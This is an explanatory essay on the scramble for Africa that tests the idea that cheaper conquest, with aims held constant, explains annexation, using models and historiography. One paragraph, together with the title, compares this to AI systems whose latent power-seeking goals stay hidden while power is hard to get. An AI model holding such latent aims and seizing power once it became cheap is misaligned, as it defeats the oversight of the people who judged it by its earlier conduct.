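# Falling costs and constant aims: cheaper conquest, colonial annexation and power-seeking AI

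## What does it mean to explain annexation by falling costs?

In the partition of Africa, or scramble for Africa, European states conquered and divided nearly the whole continent between about 1880 and 1914. Before then, they had mostly traded there. *The Partitioning of Africa* (Bolt, 2016) dates the commercial tie to the fifteenth century, when the Portuguese landed in West Africa. For some four hundred years afterwards, Europeans bought slaves, gold, ivory and palm oil there but governed little beyond their coastal settlements.

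One explanation is that Europeans had long wanted what empire offered, and annexed territory once conquering and governing it became cheap enough. In the same way, shoppers buy something they have always wanted when its price drops. But other explanations fit the same thirty years, so it matters exactly what must have stayed the same and what must have changed for this one to be right.

### The partition in outline

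Africa covers more than 28 million square kilometres (Boahen 1990, *Africa under Colonial Domination 1880-1935*). In 1880 African kings, queens and heads of clans and lineages still governed about 80 percent of it, according to the French text of Boahen's opening chapter, *L'Afrique Face au Défi Colonial*. European holdings were mostly trading posts in natural harbours (Paine, Qiu and Ricart-Huguet 2024, *Endogenous Colonial Borders*). The large exceptions were Algeria in the north, which France had begun to conquer in 1830, and the Cape Colony in the south, which the Dutch founded in 1652 and the British took over in the early nineteenth century.

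Between 1876 and 1879, the French government prepared its decision to push inland from Senegal. Britain occupied Egypt in 1882. In the same years, the explorer Henry Morton Stanley collected concessions from rulers along the Congo for King Leopold II of Belgium, while the naval officer Pierre de Brazza signed treaties nearby for France. Chancellor Bismarck doubted that colonies were of much use, but he claimed Togo, Cameroon and what is now Namibia for Germany in 1884, and mainland Tanzania in 1885. Portugal expanded inland from its old footholds in Angola and Mozambique, and Italy and Spain took smaller shares. Britain and France were the main powers. According to figures in *An Economic Rationale for the West African Scramble* (Frankema, Williamson and Woltjer, 2018), the areas they came to rule supplied more than 90 percent of the continent's commodity trade throughout the century.

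Paine and colleagues studied each of the 107 borders between African colonies, and their results suggest that the Berlin Conference of 1884–85 contributed little to the partition. The conference drew frontiers only for Leopold's Congo, and most of those later changed. The median border first took shape in 1891 and reached its final form in 1908. Popular accounts often say the powers divided the continent at the conference, while Bolt makes the milder claim that they set ground rules there for the conquest that followed. Paine and colleagues also found that in 1887 Europeans claimed 56 percent of the land within 300 kilometres of the coast, but only 22 percent of the land farther inland (14 percent excluding the Congo). The inland share had reached 58 percent by 1895 and 90 percent by 1902.

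European powers still had to win control of the territory they had claimed on maps. The Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now northern Nigeria, fell to the British only in 1903, and the Igbo communities in the south held out until 1910. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Ethiopia and Liberia were the only African states still independent when the First World War began.

The partition of Africa was part of a larger European expansion. The historian Daniel Headrick, in *Imperialism and Technology* (2010), the introduction to his history of Western conquest, cites an estimate that Europeans controlled 35 percent of the world's land in 1800 and 84.4 percent in 1914. An online encyclopedia entry, daviddarling.info's *imperialism in the 19th century*, describes the 84 percent as including the former colonies in the Americas, most of which had been independent for decades, so the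 figure measures the reach of Europeans and their descendants more than the size of their empires. Much of the rise also came early. A school textbook chapter, Cambridge University Press' *European imperial expansion*, puts the share at two-thirds by 1870. Africa makes up about a fifth of the world's land, and Africans still governed four-fifths of the continent in 1880. That area is some 16 percent of the world's land, or about a third of the increase between 1800 and 1914.

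*The Imperialism of Free Trade* (Gallagher and Robinson, 1953) lists the territories that Britain alone occupied or annexed between 1841 and 1851: New Zealand, the Gold Coast, Labuan, Natal, the Punjab, Sind and Hong Kong. If Europeans were annexing land this quickly elsewhere while the African interior stayed closed to them, then they wanted territory before the partition of Africa. Something held them back in the African interior in particular, and it had gone by the 1890s.

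### Wanting more, gaining more, paying less

There are three broad explanations for why Europeans annexed Africa when they did: they came to want more, Africa became worth more to them, or taking it came to cost them less.

Boahen leans towards a change in wants. On his account African rulers had kept Europeans on the coast for two or three hundred years and saw no reason why they could not go on doing so. They did not know that the Europeans they were about to face had new political objectives and economic needs, and now sought direct political control as well as trade. There is plenty to put under this heading. Racial doctrines that presented conquest as natural were at their height between 1880 and 1920, by Bolt's dating, and France's defeat by Prussia in 1871 left French politicians looking for national grandeur somewhere else. (Boahen's passage goes on to the steamship, the railway and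 the machine gun, so he does not rest everything on wants.)

The case that Africa became worth more rests mainly on trade statistics. Frankema and colleagues calculated that West Africa's terms of trade, the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports, rose by 1.9 percent a year from 1835 to 1885, faster than incomes grew in Britain. The gain mattered much more to France than to Britain. In the decades before the scramble, West Africa supplied between 9 and 15 percent of the exports of France's colonial possessions, compared with 1 or 2 percent of the exports of Britain's. This fits with the French having moved first into the West African interior.

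Steamboats, quinine and better rifles are among the usual explanations for the falling cost of conquest, and Headrick is the historian most closely associated with them. He complains that older histories dwelt on the motives of missionaries, merchants and generals and took the means for granted. Frankema and colleagues accept that conquest was getting cheaper too. They argue that as costs fell and trade revenues rose, the gap between them narrowed until partition became politically defensible at home.

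Unlike the other answers, the falling-cost answer is incomplete by itself. If a government sees nothing to gain from a territory, making it cheaper to seize changes nothing. For example, steamships and quinine were as useful on the Slave and Ivory Coasts of West Africa as in Senegambia (the region of Senegal and the Gambia). Yet in the mid-nineteenth century, French governments built forts in Senegambia, where the gum and groundnut trades were growing, and scaled back farther south, where trade was shrinking. Falling costs do not explain that choice. Headrick himself calls technology a necessary explanation of the conquests but does not call it sufficient.

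So an explanation from falling costs must include a motive that existed before the costs fell. It is the main kind of what can be called a constant-aims explanation, in which the actor's aims stay the same and its circumstances change. Headrick also thinks that a technological advantage is itself a motive for imperialism, because the power to coerce people creates a temptation to do it. This is awkward for any constant-aims explanation, because the temptation could equally be read as an old wish that people could finally act on or as a new wish that the machine gun produced, and in the second case aims were not constant.

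### Terms

Under formal rule, a foreign state governs a territory and claims legal authority over it, usually after annexing it or declaring a protectorate. Britain established formal rule in Natal by annexing it in 1843. Under informal control, a state has decisive influence over a territory through trade, treaties, loans or threats, without governing it. Britain had informal control over the Boer republics, the inland states of Dutch-descended settlers in southern Africa, between 1852 and 1877, because they depended on British ports and Britain kept them from getting harbours of their own. Gallagher and Robinson regard the difference as one of degree and point out how easily a region could change from one to the other.

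The cost of conquest is the money, lives and political risk spent on taking a territory. France's conquest of Algeria is a standard example of a costly conquest. The cost of administration is the continuing expense of governing, policing and defending the territory afterwards, less the revenue raised there. Egypt shows why the distinction matters. William Gladstone's government sent its army in 1882 to restore the Egyptian ruler to power and then leave, but the expedition so damaged the existing government that Britain became responsible for the country's defence, debts and development, which cost more than the invasion.

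Paine and colleagues report that trading companies, missionaries and colonial agents kept petitioning for the resources to move inland, and that European ministries kept refusing because they did not want to pay for running larger territories of uncertain value. Lord Salisbury still made this argument in 1888, when as prime minister he declined to help the missions in Nyasaland (now Malawi) on the ground that Britain would be risking "tremendous sacrifices for a very doubtful gain".

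A latent motive is an aim that an actor already has but does not act on, because the costs of acting outweigh the gains. France provides the best West African example. In the 1850s Louis Faidherbe, the governor of Senegal, proposed to link Senegambia, Algeria and the inland cities of the middle Niger, and plans for a railway into the interior were circulating in the same decade. But the cost of an invasion looked prohibitive. By the mid-1860s France was occupied with wars in Mexico and Indochina, and it shelved the plans, reviving them only in the late 1870s. The aim was thus on record some twenty years before anyone acted on it at scale, as the falling-cost explanation requires. This does not show that France acted because costs fell. In the interval the groundnut trade had grown and France had lost its war with Prussia, so the other two answers could also explain the revival.

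The petitions also raise the question of whose motive it was, since "Europeans" did not act as a single group or share one budget. A Bordeaux merchant who lobbied for a railway paid little of the cost of the war that would clear its path, and his wishes were not latent, because he stated them at every opportunity. The government in Paris weighed the gain against the expense and held back. Historians who say that costs fell should therefore mean the costs to whoever was paying.

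### Preference and valuation

"Europeans came to want Africa more" can mean that their preferences changed or that their valuation of Africa rose, and much of the confusion on this subject comes from conflating the two. A preference here is a ranking of outcomes, such as more profit over less or national glory over obscurity. A valuation is the worth an actor places on a particular thing, given that ranking and the state of the world. Valuations can therefore change a great deal while preferences stay the same.

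Suppose a trader cares only about profit, and a district yields 1,000 tons of palm oil a year, which he can buy and ship to Liverpool for £25 a ton. If oil sells there for £30 a ton, he makes £5,000 a year from the district. If the price rises to £35, he makes £10,000. He now values the district twice as highly and would presumably lobby harder for his country to annex it, even though he cares about profit exactly as much as before.

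Beliefs, as well as prices, affect how much a government values a territory. French officials believed the inland savannah states had gold deposits of nearly mythical size, and in the 1870s and 1880s exaggerated reports of the Congo's riches circulated in Europe. A government that believed such stories would value the territory more, even if prices and its preferences stayed the same. Rivals have a similar effect, since a coast open to all merchants becomes worth annexing once a competitor looks ready to close it.

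An explanation can hold an actor's aims constant without relying on falling costs. Higher groundnut prices, rumours of gold and a rival's gunboat could also lead to annexation without changing those aims. To credit falling costs in particular, one has to show that these other circumstances don't explain the annexation, which is hard for West Africa. Frankema and colleagues split the growth in what West African exports could buy between 1853 and 1885 into price and volume. Better relative prices accounted for 55 percent of the growth in French West Africa and 32 percent in British West Africa. Palm oil, the main British interest, was losing value relative to imports before 1885, while gum and groundnuts, the main French interests, kept gaining. A British palm-oil trader therefore had less reason than a French groundnut trader to think each ton worth fighting over, though the British were shipping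 more tons every year.

The palm-oil example also has a problem, because a higher price makes trading more profitable whether or not anyone governs the place. A merchant who can already buy all the oil he wants on the beach gains nothing from annexation. The benefit that should count is how much more he would gain from formal rule than from informal control or from his government staying out. Anthony Hopkins, a historian of West Africa whose work Frankema and colleagues discuss, suggests what that benefit might have been at Lagos, which Britain took in 1861. Merchants there sold on credit in a region whose currency was not convertible. They wanted security for their loans, including land titles that could be bought and sold, and they needed a government able to enforce it. Hopkins also thinks that falling palm-oil prices helped to bring on the scramble, because African states responded with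 tolls and tariffs that European traders wanted removed. On his reading, a territory could become more attractive to annex as its main export lost value.

Latent motives are mostly invisible, which makes all this harder to sort out. Before 1880, a government that wanted the interior but was deterred by the cost would have stayed on the coast, as would a government with no interest in it, and only documents like Faidherbe's plans let us tell them apart. People who study AI ask the same question about AI systems, because a system whose goals favour taking power could behave just like one without such goals while power is hard to get. If the difference showed only once power was easy to get, good behaviour before then would be weak evidence of how the system would behave afterwards.

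## How can falling costs lead to annexation when aims stay the same?

A government considering an African territory in 1870 had roughly three options: stay out, settle for informal control, or impose formal rule. A fall in costs can move a government from one option to another even if its aims stay the same, as a small model with invented numbers illustrates.

The three options are points on a scale. *An Institutional Theory of Direct and Indirect Rule* (2011) treats formal and informal empire as a matter of how much authority a dominant power delegates to a weaker one, a choice that feudal monarchies and national governments also face. Many arrangements fall between the three options, such as a protectorate whose ruler controls the courts but not foreign policy, but the model below includes only the three.

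### The three-option model

Let staying out of a territory be worth 0 to a state. Informal control yields benefits worth VI a year and costs CI a year. Formal rule yields VF and costs CF. The state annexes the territory when VF − CF is greater than both VI − CI and 0.

All four quantities have to be in the same unit, say thousands of pounds a year. Conquest is a one-time cost, so it has to be converted to an annual one. For example, a £1 million war financed by a loan at 3 percent costs £30,000 a year in interest. CF is that annual charge plus the cost of administration. Local taxes are already subtracted from the cost of administration, so VF excludes them. CF also includes soldiers' deaths and voters' anger, though no treasury put a price on them.

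Suppose VF = 100, CF = 80, VI = 60 and CI = 30. Formal rule would leave the state 20 better off than staying out, but informal control would leave it 30 better off, so the state doesn't annex. The table lists three changes that would each lead it to annex.

| Change | Informal control (VI − CI) | Formal rule (VF − CF) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 − 30 = 30 | 100 − 80 = 20 | Informal control |
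| CF falls to 60 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 100 − 60 = 40 | Annexation |
| CI rises to 50 | 60 − 50 = 10 | 100 − 80 = 20 | Annexation |
| VF rises to 115 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 115 − 80 = 35 | Annexation |

Formal rule is worth 40 more to the state than informal control but initially costs 50 more. The state annexes once the extra value exceeds the extra cost, which happens when CF drops below 70 if the other numbers stay fixed. A CF of 70 is therefore the annexation threshold, below which formal rule has a higher net value to the state than informal control or staying out.

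Better rifles could bring CF down to 60. CI might rise to 50 if a friendly ruler died and his heirs fought over the succession, so that merchants needed a gunboat to collect their debts. VF might rise to 115 because groundnuts fetched more in Marseille, or because a rival looked ready to close the coast. In each case the government would annex the same territory, even though its aims had not changed.

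A change in tastes could also produce that atlas. If voters began to take more pride in empire, VF could rise from 100 to 115, and the arithmetic would be the same as if a change in the price of groundnuts had raised it. The model therefore shows that annexation is possible with constant aims, but not that aims were in fact constant. Testing that requires records of military spending, prices and local politics. The timing of annexations also helps, since those caused by a new rifle should follow its spread across many regions, while those caused by failing informal control should follow local crises.

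### Cheaper than what?

When something becomes cheaper and more people buy it, the lower price may not be the main cause. *Technology diffusion* (Stokey 2021) reviews research by the economists Manuelli and Seshadri on American tractors. Tractors came on the market in 1910, and their price, adjusted for quality, fell most sharply before 1920, yet few farmers bought them in that decade. Ownership then rose steadily until 1960. Wages hardly moved until the mid-1930s, then climbed steeply until the end of the Second World War. Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the rapid adoption of those years largely to the rise in wages. Tractors save labour, so they became a better buy as labour became more expensive. In the three-option model, the rise in wages corresponds to a rise in CI, the cost of the alternative.

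The same problem arises when a technology makes both options cheaper. Steamships and telegraphs helped governors, but they also helped consuls and merchants who didn't want to govern anyone. Suppose new transport cuts CF from 80 to 60 and CI from 30 to 15. Formal rule is now worth 40 and informal control 45, so the state still doesn't annex. In this example, the state annexes only if the fall in CF exceeds the fall in CI by more than 10.

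In a model that Stokey takes from the economist Chen, cheaper capital makes both traditional and modern farming more profitable, but modern farming gains proportionately more because it uses more capital. Formal rule presumably needed more soldiers and river transport than a trade treaty did. If so, cheaper soldiers and transport should likewise have favoured formal rule. This is uncertain, because steam also made it cheaper to keep a gunboat off the coast, a classic instrument of informal control.

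The quality of the alternative matters as much as its cost. In *Innovation and Diffusion*, Hall (2004) compares the radio with the automatic clothes washer, both of which reached American households in the early 1920s. Radio spread much faster, perhaps partly because families could already wash clothes in a manual machine but had no substitute for a radio. By the same reasoning, cheaper conquest should have had the least effect where merchants and consuls already got most of what they wanted.

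Some territories may have had no usable form of informal control. Suppose CI is 70 because no local ruler can guarantee the roads, while VI is still 60, VF is 100 and CF is 130. Both options lose money, so the state stays out. If CF then falls to 90, formal rule yields a net gain of 10 and the state annexes the territory without first trying informal control. Parts of the inland savannah may have been like this. To an observer, decades of apparent indifference followed by an invasion would look like a change in the state's aims.

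### Getting in and getting out

A government cannot recover what it has spent on a conquest. Economists call this a sunk cost, and Hall argues that sunk costs make people slow to adopt a new technology and even slower to give it up.

To apply this to conquest, split the original CF of 80 into 30 of interest on the war loan and 50 of administration. A boom lifts VF to 115 and the state annexes. The boom ends and VF falls back to 100, a level at which the state would never have gone in. But it owes the 30 of interest whether it stays or leaves. It therefore compares 100 − 50 = 50 from staying with the 30 it would get by returning to informal control, and it stays. VF would have to fall below 80 before leaving made sense, although it had to exceed 110 before entering did. An empire can outlast the conditions that produced it by a long way. (The sum also assumes that informal control would still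 be there to return to. In Egypt after 1882 this was doubtful.)

Sunk costs also give a government reason to delay. Hall points out that a possible adopter chooses between acting now and acting later, and that waiting to learn more has some value when the benefits are uncertain. A French minister who wasn't sure whether the interior held any gold could reasonably have waited even after the expected gain covered the expected cost. Annexation could then come years after the fall in costs that made it worthwhile, unless a rival was likely to get there first.

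### Why a gradual fall can produce a sudden burst

A gradual fall in the cost of conquest can lead to sudden annexation. Costs might well have fallen gradually through the nineteenth century, while European powers annexed most of the African interior within about twenty years, but this difference in pace doesn't rule out the falling-cost explanation.

Falling costs can lead to annexation, even when aims stay the same, if many territories have similar annexation thresholds. New products often spread slowly, then fast, then slowly again, so the number of users over time follows an S-shaped curve. Hall shows that simple assumptions are enough to generate this curve: buyers differ in how much they would gain, most would gain close to the average amount, each buys when the gain exceeds the cost, and the cost falls steadily.

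Suppose the thresholds of 100 territories form a bell curve around CF = 70 with a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds lie between 65 and 75. CF starts at 95 and falls by 1 each year. Despite this steady fall, the state annexes about 2 territories in the first fifteen years and about 95 in the next twenty. If the standard deviation were 20, the state would annex only about 38 in those same twenty years.

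Neighbouring territories probably had similar thresholds, because they often had the same diseases and sold the same few crops, and the same European armies would have had to invade them. If the thresholds were identical, there would be no gradual phase. Stokey notes that in the simplest version of the farming model, where the new method has no fixed cost, either every farmer adopts it or none does. With a fixed cost, the most able farmers adopt first and others follow as capital gets cheaper.

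The rush of European claims on inland Africa after 1887 could easily be the upper part of an S-curve, but this is weak evidence for falling costs because Hall describes a second model that produces the same shape. In that model, everyone has identical tastes, the cost never changes, and people adopt a product when they hear about it from a neighbour. The colonial counterpart would be governments copying one another or reacting to one another's claims.

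Even well-documented bursts can be hard to explain. The diesel locomotive was more efficient than steam from the beginning. It was invented in 1912 and American railways first used it in 1925, but only about 10 percent of their locomotives were diesels in 1945. By 1955 almost 90 percent were. Stokey calls the slow start a puzzle and suggests that the Depression and the war may have discouraged the large initial investment, and that rising wages may have hastened the later switch.

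Conquest can also come in a burst because it requires a minimum capability. An expedition with half the strength it needs loses or turns back rather than winning half the territory, and the money spent on it is wasted. According to *Imperialism and Technology*, European weapons, tactics and organisation had taken conquest about as far as they could by the early nineteenth century, as the British found when they lost in Afghanistan. Steamboats then let Europeans enter shallow seas and rivers, medicine helped more of them survive malaria, and a revolution in firearms made expansion "cheap, easy, and rapid".

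These advances depended on one another. A steamboat could carry soldiers up the Niger but could not stop them dying of fever. If an invasion needed transport, medicine and firepower together, steady progress in each would have added little territory until the slowest was good enough. A similar dependence delayed the adoption of electric power in American factories. As Hall recounts, owners had to redesign the whole factory's layout to use it, and the changeover took about forty years.

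The cost of conquest may drop sharply again once the invader is far stronger than the defender. A ruler who thinks he has a reasonable chance of winning will spend money and lives on resistance, while one who has watched his neighbours lose to machine guns may sign any treaty the invader offers. The invader then avoids the cost of most of the fighting, on top of what it gains from better weapons.

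### Gartzke and Rohner's model

The three-option model takes the cost of conquest as given. *The political economy of imperialism, decolonization, and development* (Gartzke and Rohner, 2010) derives that cost from what the conquerors could have been doing at home.

There are two countries, a possible coloniser and a target. The coloniser has a fixed supply of labour, which we can set at 1, and divides it between production (L) and conquest (F), so that L + F = 1. Labour used for conquest is effort spent on appropriation, that is, on taking what others have. The coloniser's payoff is

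αLᵃKᵇ + [½ + θ(ρF − ρ_S D)]K_S

The part before the plus sign is what the coloniser produces at home:

- K is its capital at home.
- α is its productivity, or how much it gets out of given amounts of labour and capital.
- a and b measure how strongly output responds to labour and capital. With a = ½, for example, 1 percent more labour gives about half a percent more output. Since a is below 1, each extra worker adds less than the one before.

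The rest is what it takes from the target:

- K_S is the target's capital, such as land and minerals.
- ρ is the coloniser's fighting effectiveness per unit of effort, and ρ_S is the target's.
- D is the effort the target puts into defence.
- θ measures how much a military advantage affects the division of the spoils.

The expression in square brackets is the coloniser's share of the target's capital. If the two sides bring equal effective force (ρF = ρ_S D), each gets half. That split makes little sense for a state that sends no army. In an appendix, Gartzke and Rohner treat staying out as a separate option and give such a state only its home production.

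How much labour should the coloniser keep at home? Moving a little labour from production to conquest loses some output, and the loss per unit of labour is aαKᵇ/L¹⁻ᵃ. This is the opportunity cost of conquest, meaning what the people involved would have produced in their best other use. It rises as L falls, because the workers who remain at home each have more capital to work with. The gain per unit of labour moved is θρK_S, which is the same however much labour has already moved. The coloniser does best when the loss and the gain are equal:

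aαKᵇ/L¹⁻ᵃ = θρK_S

Economists call this a first-order condition. Solving it for L gives the best amount of labour to keep at home:

L* = [aαKᵇ/(θρK_S)]^(1/(1−a))

Fighting effectiveness, ρ, is in the denominator, so when it rises, L* falls and more labour goes into conquest. Home productivity, α, is in the numerator, so when it rises, more people stay at work instead of going to fight. Capital at home has the same effect as productivity, and more labour goes into conquest when the target is richer.

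Suppose, for example, that a = ½, αKᵇ = 100, θ = 1, K_S = 100 and ρ = 0.625. Then L* = (50/62.5)² = 0.64, so 36 percent of the coloniser's labour goes into conquest. If better rifles raise ρ by 12 percent, to 0.7, that share rises to 49 percent. If ρ stays at 0.625 and home productivity rises by 10 percent, the share falls to 23 percent. A 25 percent rise in home productivity brings L* to 1 and ends conquest, even though the army is no less effective.

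The model also has a capability threshold. The coloniser has only 1 unit of labour, so it keeps everyone at home when the formula gives 1 or more. This happens when ρ is at most aαKᵇ/(θK_S), which is 0.5 in the example. Below that level, even the first soldier would be worth more in a factory.

Industrialisation raised both sides of this comparison, because the industry that made steamboats and repeating rifles also made British and French workers more productive at home. If α and ρ both rise by 10 percent, L* doesn't change. Within this model, falling costs can explain the partition only if the means of conquest improved faster than the productivity of the people who would have to do the conquering. Histories that list the new weapons usually leave out this comparison.

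Gartzke and Rohner count administrative capacity as well as weapons in ρ, and they argue that a colonised population reduces ρ through sabotage and refusal to cooperate, as in Gandhi's campaign of civil disobedience in India. Military technology also spreads to the people it was first used against, which raises ρ_S. The target's strength does not appear in the formula for L*, because in this model each extra unit of the coloniser's effort wins the same additional share however strong the defence is. A strong defence still reduces the coloniser's total payoff, so it affects whether conquest is worth attempting.

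That question matters more once there is a fixed cost. In the appendix, Gartzke and Rohner add a cost, W, that the coloniser pays if it does any conquering at all. In the example with ρ = 0.625, if the target's effective defence, ρ_S D, is 0.4, the coloniser produces 80 at home and takes 32.5 from the target. Its total before paying W is 112.5, compared with 100 if it had stayed out, so if W is 12.5 it is indifferent between the two. If ρ then rises while the defence stays constant, the coloniser goes from doing nothing just below 0.625 to putting 36 percent of its labour into conquest just above it. A small improvement in weapons can therefore have a very large effect, even with a single target.

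Gartzke and Rohner's model leaves out informal control, though they mention that a military advantage can also produce vassal states and similar arrangements. The model can therefore help explain why CF fell or rose, but not why a government would give up a cheap treaty for an expensive colony.

### Does the desire for territory vary?

Gartzke and Rohner present their theory partly as an answer to realism, the school of international relations that explains states' behavior by their competition for power and security. In their reading, realists assume that all states want territory and so expand whenever they are strong enough. Gartzke and Rohner instead treat the desire for territory as varying with conditions. They ask whether powerful countries stopped building empires because they became "kinder and gentler" or because the logic of empire changed, and they argue for the second explanation.

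This differs from the constant-aims view mostly in vocabulary, though it sounds like a rejection of it, and a realist could accept all of the algebra. The coloniser in the model has the same payoff function throughout, and always wants more home production and more of the target's capital. The amount of effort worth putting into conquest varies with α, ρ and K_S. As with the palm-oil trader, the coloniser's valuation of territory changes while its preferences stay the same.

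The two sides disagree about why a state that could easily take territory might choose not to. On Gartzke and Rohner's account, its people may simply prefer to do other things. A realist has to explain the restraint by some cost or danger. States do sometimes leave a great advantage unused, and *Imperialism and Technology* gives the example of the nuclear powers, which have avoided using their atomic weapons since 1945. But fear of retaliation could explain much of that, so the example is consistent with both accounts.

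A harder problem with crediting falling costs is that ρ and K_S appear in the formula only as a product. If the public came to value each acre of empire 12 percent more out of pride, and nothing else changed, L* would rise by as much as if rifles became 12 percent better. In the example, either change raises the share of labour going into conquest from 36 to 49 percent. If better rifles also make people keener on conquest, as Headrick suspects, the two would rise together and be even harder to separate.

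## What did "informal if possible, formal if necessary" mean?

The best-known account of nineteenth-century British expansion centres on informal control, which Gartzke and Rohner's model leaves out. In their 1953 article, Gallagher and Robinson argued that Britain wanted much the same things overseas throughout the century, preferred to get them without governing anyone, and annexed territory when that stopped working. Historians usually shorten this to "informal if possible, formal if necessary", though the article's wording is "informally if possible and formally if necessary". In *Informal Empire*, a history of the term, Attard (2022) quotes another historian's suggestion that the 1953 article is the most cited historical article.

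### The lull that wasn't

Before 1953 most historians divided the Victorian age into two periods. In the middle decades, free traders supposedly regarded colonies as a waste of money and Britain lost interest in them. After about 1880 the belief in free trade weakened and enthusiasm for empire replaced it. Both admirers and enemies of the empire told the story this way. Lenin, for example, wrote that the leading British politicians of 1840 to 1860 thought the liberation of the colonies both inevitable and desirable. On this view, Britain annexed so much of Africa because the British had come to want more territory.

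Britain kept annexing territory during the supposed age of indifference to empire. It took seven territories between 1841 and 1851. Over the next twenty years, as Gallagher and Robinson point out, it added Oudh, Berar, Lower Burma, Kowloon and Lagos, among others, and founded new colonies in Queensland and British Columbia. In 1865 a parliamentary committee made a much-quoted case for giving up all but one of the West African settlements, but those settlements were growing even while the committee sat. William Gladstone's first government, which one older historian took as the high point of anti-imperialism, annexed Griqualand West in southern Africa in 1871.

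Gallagher and Robinson also objected that historians had counted only the land Britain governed, which they compared to judging an iceberg by the part above the water. More than 20 million people left the British Isles between 1812 and 1914, and nearly 70 percent of them went outside the empire. By 1880 the British had about £1,187 million in credit abroad, no more than a sixth of it in the empire. The empire never bought much more than a third of Britain's exports in any year of the century. These figures show that the British could do most of their business without ruling their customers, but not that Britain controlled those customers. A loan to an American railway, for example, gave the British government no say over the United States.

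The article relies mainly on Latin America for its examples of control. Britain's navy had carried the Portuguese royal family to safety in Brazil, and in 1810 Britain obtained a treaty that set a lower tariff there on British goods than on Portuguese ones. When Spain's colonies broke away, the foreign secretary George Canning recognised Buenos Aires, Mexico and Colombia by signing commercial treaties with them, and wrote that Spanish America would be "English" unless Britain badly mismanaged its affairs. By 1913 British investors had £999 million in the region, a quarter of all their overseas investment.

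In the decades in between, British trade made Argentina's coast rich and left its interior behind, which helped to start a civil war. Investment collapsed in 1827. General Rosas then came to power and was uncooperative, and his designs on Montevideo led to the Río de la Plata being closed to commerce. Britain intervened several times in the 1840s to reopen the river, but Gallagher and Robinson argue that the pull of British trade did more than any of these interventions to bring Rosas down. Once Argentina and Brazil were exporting on a large scale, the people who lived off the exports worked in local politics to protect the conditions they needed, and Britain had little reason to interfere.

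In this account, the late Victorians were just as keen as their predecessors to avoid governing. Between 1884 and 1886 Britain recognised Portuguese, Congolese and German claims in Africa in return for guarantees of free trade. British merchants could go on trading while other governments paid to rule the territory. Britain also chartered private companies to administer new regions at their own expense. Ministers annexed more often than before because such arrangements failed more often.

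### What decided the method

Gallagher and Robinson list six things that determined how tightly Britain controlled a region:

- its economic value
- the strength of its political structure
- the readiness of its rulers to cooperate with British commercial or strategic purposes
- the ability of its society to go through economic change without outside control
- how far politics at home and abroad permitted Britain to intervene
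- how far European rivals left Britain a free hand

Informal control worked best where a government was strong enough to enforce contracts and keep roads open, but either unable or unwilling to refuse what was asked of it. The United States was strong enough to refuse. It industrialised behind tariffs, despite opposition from the cotton South, and blocked British attempts to turn Texas, Mexico and Central America into informal dependencies. China's government, by contrast, was too weak. Britain forced China's ports open in two wars but gained few customers, and the pressure contributed to the strains behind the Taiping Rebellion, an enormous civil war. Britain saw China's weakness as an embarrassment and propped up the government in Peking.

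The article attributes the turn to formal rule in tropical Africa to two of these conditions, the arrival of foreign rivals and the comparative scarcity of large, strong African states through which Britain could work. The second claim is doubtful as a general rule. Sokoto, Asante and Buganda were all large, organised states, and Britain took all three. If local strength kept regions under informal influence, it should have done so there. The arrival of rivals must therefore explain more of the turn to formal rule than the article allows.

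Rivals made informal control more expensive in two ways. First, once France or Germany could close a coast, a treaty with the local ruler no longer secured much. Second, the law on protectorates changed in 1885. Until then, a state could cheaply warn other powers off a region by declaring a protectorate, because it took on no duty to police or administer the place. The new law imposed that duty. Gallagher and Robinson give this only a sentence, but it is unusually clean evidence for their view, because the change can be dated and was unrelated to weapons.

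### Egypt, 1882

Egypt is the article's main example of informal control destroying the local government on which it relied.

In the 1870s foreign loans and what Gallagher and Robinson call predatory bankers ruined the finances of the khedive, Egypt's ruler. Britain and France took joint control of the country's finances to protect the bondholders and make Egypt a safe borrower again. The British government saw this as a modest step, well short of conquest, but it provoked anti-European feeling because many Egyptians saw foreigners running the treasury for the benefit of other foreigners. In 1881 an army officer, Arabi Pasha, led a revolt, after which the khedive could no longer guarantee the debt payments or the safety of the Suez Canal, Britain's shortest sea route to India.

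Gladstone's cabinet agreed to intervene, some members because of the canal, some because of the bondholders, and some because they feared France would get there first. They intended the army to restore the khedive and leave, but the invasion destroyed what authority his government had left. Britain had to stay, and Gladstone concluded that "we are an Egyptian government."

Each attempt to make informal control work had thus made it harder to continue. A khedive who taxed his subjects to pay foreign creditors lost authority, which made him less useful to those creditors. Gallagher and Robinson think this was common outside the regions of European settlement, where local political structures tended to "wear out" with use. So informal control could become harder to maintain even if no rival appeared, because Europeans had been relying on it.

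In 1884 the Foreign Office decided that the occupation of Egypt had left Britain too exposed to compete for West Africa. It proposed to let other powers take territory there, as long as trade stayed free, and to seek compensation in the east, where territory mattered more to the defence of India. Britain gave up some West African claims to France, let Germany have part of East Africa, and pushed into Uganda and the rest of the Nile Valley.

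Egypt fits the argument, but the word "formal" describes British rule there less well. Egypt remained legally part of the Ottoman Empire until Britain declared a protectorate in 1914. For the thirty-two years before that, British officials governed the country without Britain claiming sovereignty over it. This supports the article's view that formal and informal empire differ only in degree, but it also shows how hard it can be to say when a government moved from one to the other.

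### Which cost changed?

Gladstone's ministers would have preferred a solvent khedive in Egypt, and they ended up with formal responsibilities because there no longer was one. In the three-option model, formal rule was no cheaper than before, but it now cost less than informal control, which had become more expensive.

Annexation can also be explained by better weapons and medicine, which made conquest cheaper. Both explanations hold aims constant, so they are easy to confuse, but they imply different things about what would have prevented annexation. If Britain occupied Egypt in 1882 because informal control had broken down, then sound Egyptian finances and a secure ruler would have prevented the occupation, however good British rifles had become. Those conditions would have made much less difference if the cause was cheaper conquest, because a British government that had always preferred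 to rule Egypt could now afford to.

*The foundations of European Expansion and Dominion* (2010) presents a theory close to the second view. It treats imperialism as a response to differences in power. Where one society is much stronger than another, somebody will try to exploit the difference and will always find reasons to do so, which makes motives secondary. China is a difficult case for this theory, because Britain showed in two wars that it could beat the Chinese government and then spent years helping that government survive. One could fairly reply that the treaty ports were themselves a way of exploiting the difference in power, but then the theory predicts only domination of some kind and is little help in predicting when a state will annex.

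The cost of conquest still matters in Gallagher and Robinson's account. They say Britain used its power to put things right only when regions failed to provide satisfactory conditions and "when their relative weakness allows". Cheap conquest therefore makes annexation possible, but the reason for annexation is the failure of informal control.

### The theory of collaboration

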